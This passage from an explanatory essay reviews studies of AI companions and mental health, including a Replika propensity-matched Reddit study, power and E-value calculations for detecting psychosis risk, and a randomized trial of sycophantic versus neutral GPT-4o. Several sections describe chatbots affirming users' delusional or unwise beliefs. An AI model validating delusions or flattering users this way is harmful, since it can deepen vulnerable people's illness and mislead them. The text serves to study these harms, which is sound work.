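*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared companion users with other people. The researchers found Reddit users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The three control groups were people who posted in forums about other chatbots, such as ChatGPT; people who posted about voice assistants; and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI.

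To make the groups similar, the researchers estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being in the Replika group given how much they posted, the words they used and how often they expressed distress. They then compared people with similar scores. Matching left 1,984 Replika users, 5,849 users of other chatbots, 5,657 voice-assistant users and 6,770 people who didn't post about AI.

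The largest difference between the groups on any measured characteristic shrank from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations.

The table shows how the Replika users' language changed relative to each control group.

| Language in posts | Against users of other chatbots | Against voice-assistant users | Against people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
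| Depression | +6% | Not significant | +15% |
| Anxiety | Not significant | −20% | Not significant |
| Interpersonal focus | +10% | +13% | +13% |

The results are mixed. Loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose relative to every control group, but so did the use of words about relating to other people, which the researchers regard as a good sign. The apparent fall in anxiety wasn't significant in their second analysis, a difference-in-differences regression.

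The large figures for loneliness are hard to interpret because more than 90 percent of the gap in the unadjusted averages came from the control groups. Their lonely language fell by 0.30 to 0.47 on the paper's scale, while Replika users' rose by only 0.03. Replika users might also have become less lonely if they had never tried Replika. But the researchers had matched people partly on lonely language, so they may have picked film fans who were having an unusually lonely year. Such people would tend to return to normal anyway, another example of regression to the mean.

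The date of someone's first forum post is also a poor substitute for the date they began using Replika. Some people may have used it for months and posted only when something went wrong. Others may have downloaded it after a bereavement that would have changed their language even without a chatbot. Yuan and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such events and that their study can't establish true causality.

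### How many people a study would need

First episodes of psychosis are rare. Suppose that 25 occur for every 100,000 person-years, meaning 100,000 people followed for one year each. Real rates vary a good deal between places. If chatbot use multiplied the risk by 1.5, users would have 37.5 episodes per 100,000 person-years. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

person-years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₀) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₀)²,

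where *r*₀ is the rate in non-users and *r*₁ the rate in users. With *r*₀ = 0.00025 and *r*₁ = 0.000375, that comes to about 314,000 person-years per group. The 981 people in the ChatGPT trial supplied about 75 in total, during which one would expect 0.02 first episodes. A trial of that size can't say anything about psychosis, whichever way its results come out. An outcome half as common would need twice as many people.

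A case-control study needs far fewer participants because it starts with patients. If one in five well people uses a chatbot heavily, about 530 patients and 530 well people would be enough to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. A region of two million people would have roughly 500 first episodes a year, so a few hospitals working together could run such a study.

Researchers could also follow people at high risk, such as those whom clinics already monitor because they show early warning signs of psychosis. If one in ten of them became psychotic within a year, a cohort study would need only about 680 people in each group to detect the same relative risk, although the result might not apply to people without such signs.

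### How strong a confounder would have to be

Even a very large cohort can't remove confounding. The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result completely:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the relative risk. For a relative risk of 1.5, this is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. A confounder associated with both heavy chatbot use and psychosis by a factor of 2.4 could produce the whole result, even if chatbots did no harm. If it had a stronger association with one of the two, a weaker association with the other would be enough.

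Chance makes the result even more fragile. If a study of the size calculated above found a relative risk of 1.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 1.1 to 2.0. A confounder with a strength of only about 1.5 could move the lower end of that interval to 1, which means no effect.

Undiagnosed early symptoms could easily be strong enough. Suppose that 10 percent of heavy users and 5 percent of non-users already have mild symptoms, and that these symptoms multiply the risk of a psychotic episode by 20. If chatbots are harmless, heavy users will still have

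(0.90 + 0.10 × 20) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 20) = 1.49

times the risk of non-users. A relative risk of 1.5 would therefore be weak evidence of harm unless the researchers had measured symptoms well at the start.

### Symptoms that come before the diagnosis

Psychosis usually begins before anyone diagnoses it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive chatbot use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as changes that may come before an obvious crisis. Any of them could be an effect of the chatbot or an early sign of illness.

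Aquilina's case report of a 13-year-old girl shows how much the date of onset matters. Her parents gave doctors a seven-day history of symptoms, but her chat log went back three months and included questions about past lives. A researcher who took the date of onset from the hospital record would place nearly all her chatting before the illness. If the questions about past lives were already a symptom, some of the chatting came after the illness began.

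Researchers should recruit people before they start using chatbots heavily, and record their sleep, unusual beliefs, drug use and family history at that point. They can also leave out everyone who falls ill in the first six months. If the relative risk then drops sharply, early illness was probably driving some of the heavy use. But this also removes anyone whom a chatbot harmed quickly, so they should report the result with and without the early cases.

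Researchers should adjust for sleep lost before heavy use begins, but not for sleep lost afterwards, which may be part of the chatbot's effect.

### The disappearing non-user

Comparisons with non-users are becoming harder as chatbots spread. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Those who have never tried one may soon be unusual in other ways, such as distrusting technology or having parents who forbid chatbots. Their health would then be a poor guide to what users' health would have been without chatbots.

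People classed as non-users may also use chatbots without mentioning it, or encounter them inside a search engine. If heavy use multiplies the risk of psychosis by 1.5, but half of the supposed non-users are heavy users, the measured relative risk falls to 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2. Detecting that would take about 1.4 million person-years per group, more than four times as many as before.

Researchers could do without non-users by comparing people who use chatbots different amounts, such as someone who asks for recipes twice a week and someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night. These people would still differ in why they use chatbots, so the comparison would still be confounded.

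### Measuring exposure to validation

Even if researchers proved that chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis, they wouldn't know whether chatbots' agreement with users was the cause, because heavy users may also lose sleep, see fewer people or fall in love with a chatbot character.

A trial that varies only how the chatbot replies can separate the effect of its agreement from other effects of using a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas in which they had done, or were considering, something unwise. All three versions had the same instructions about tone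 and style, and a second model call removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies.

People who used the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with others. The three versions did not detectably differ in their effects on emotional well-being. The sycophantic version also didn't significantly change people's intellectual humility or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person, which is some evidence against it quickly making people grandiose.

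The researchers reported no measure of delusions or suicidal thoughts. The trial was also too small to detect a change in rates of psychosis, since each of the four groups contributed roughly 20 person-years if they were about equal in size. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so agreement couldn't build up in the text the model read the way it did in the long conversations of people who reported delusions.

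People outside a trial choose their own chatbots, so the same question is harder to answer by observation. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If people who are becoming ill prefer it even more strongly, users of sycophantic products would be ill more often even if the products did no harm.

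A cohort study could at least measure how much validation people received, if participants shared their chat logs. The best measure is the share of delusional or hopeless messages that the chatbot affirmed, because a simple count would be higher for people who are more ill. This share still depends partly on how people phrase their messages, so researchers should also send a standard set of messages to the model version each person was using.

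Yuan and colleagues' claim that randomly assigning people to companion chatbots is "neither practical nor ethical" is too sweeping, given the trials above. Researchers can't ethically give people at risk of psychosis a chatbot designed to agree with delusions. But they could let a randomly chosen half of the participants keep the chatbot they already use and give the others a version that questions delusional beliefs and directs people to help, while clinicians watch for signs that either group is getting worse.

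Such a trial would be too small to detect an effect on psychotic episodes unless a company ran it on a huge scale. It could instead measure monthly how strongly participants hold unusual beliefs and how hopeless they feel. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. To find out whether that difference led to illness, the researchers would need permission to follow participants' medical records for years afterwards.
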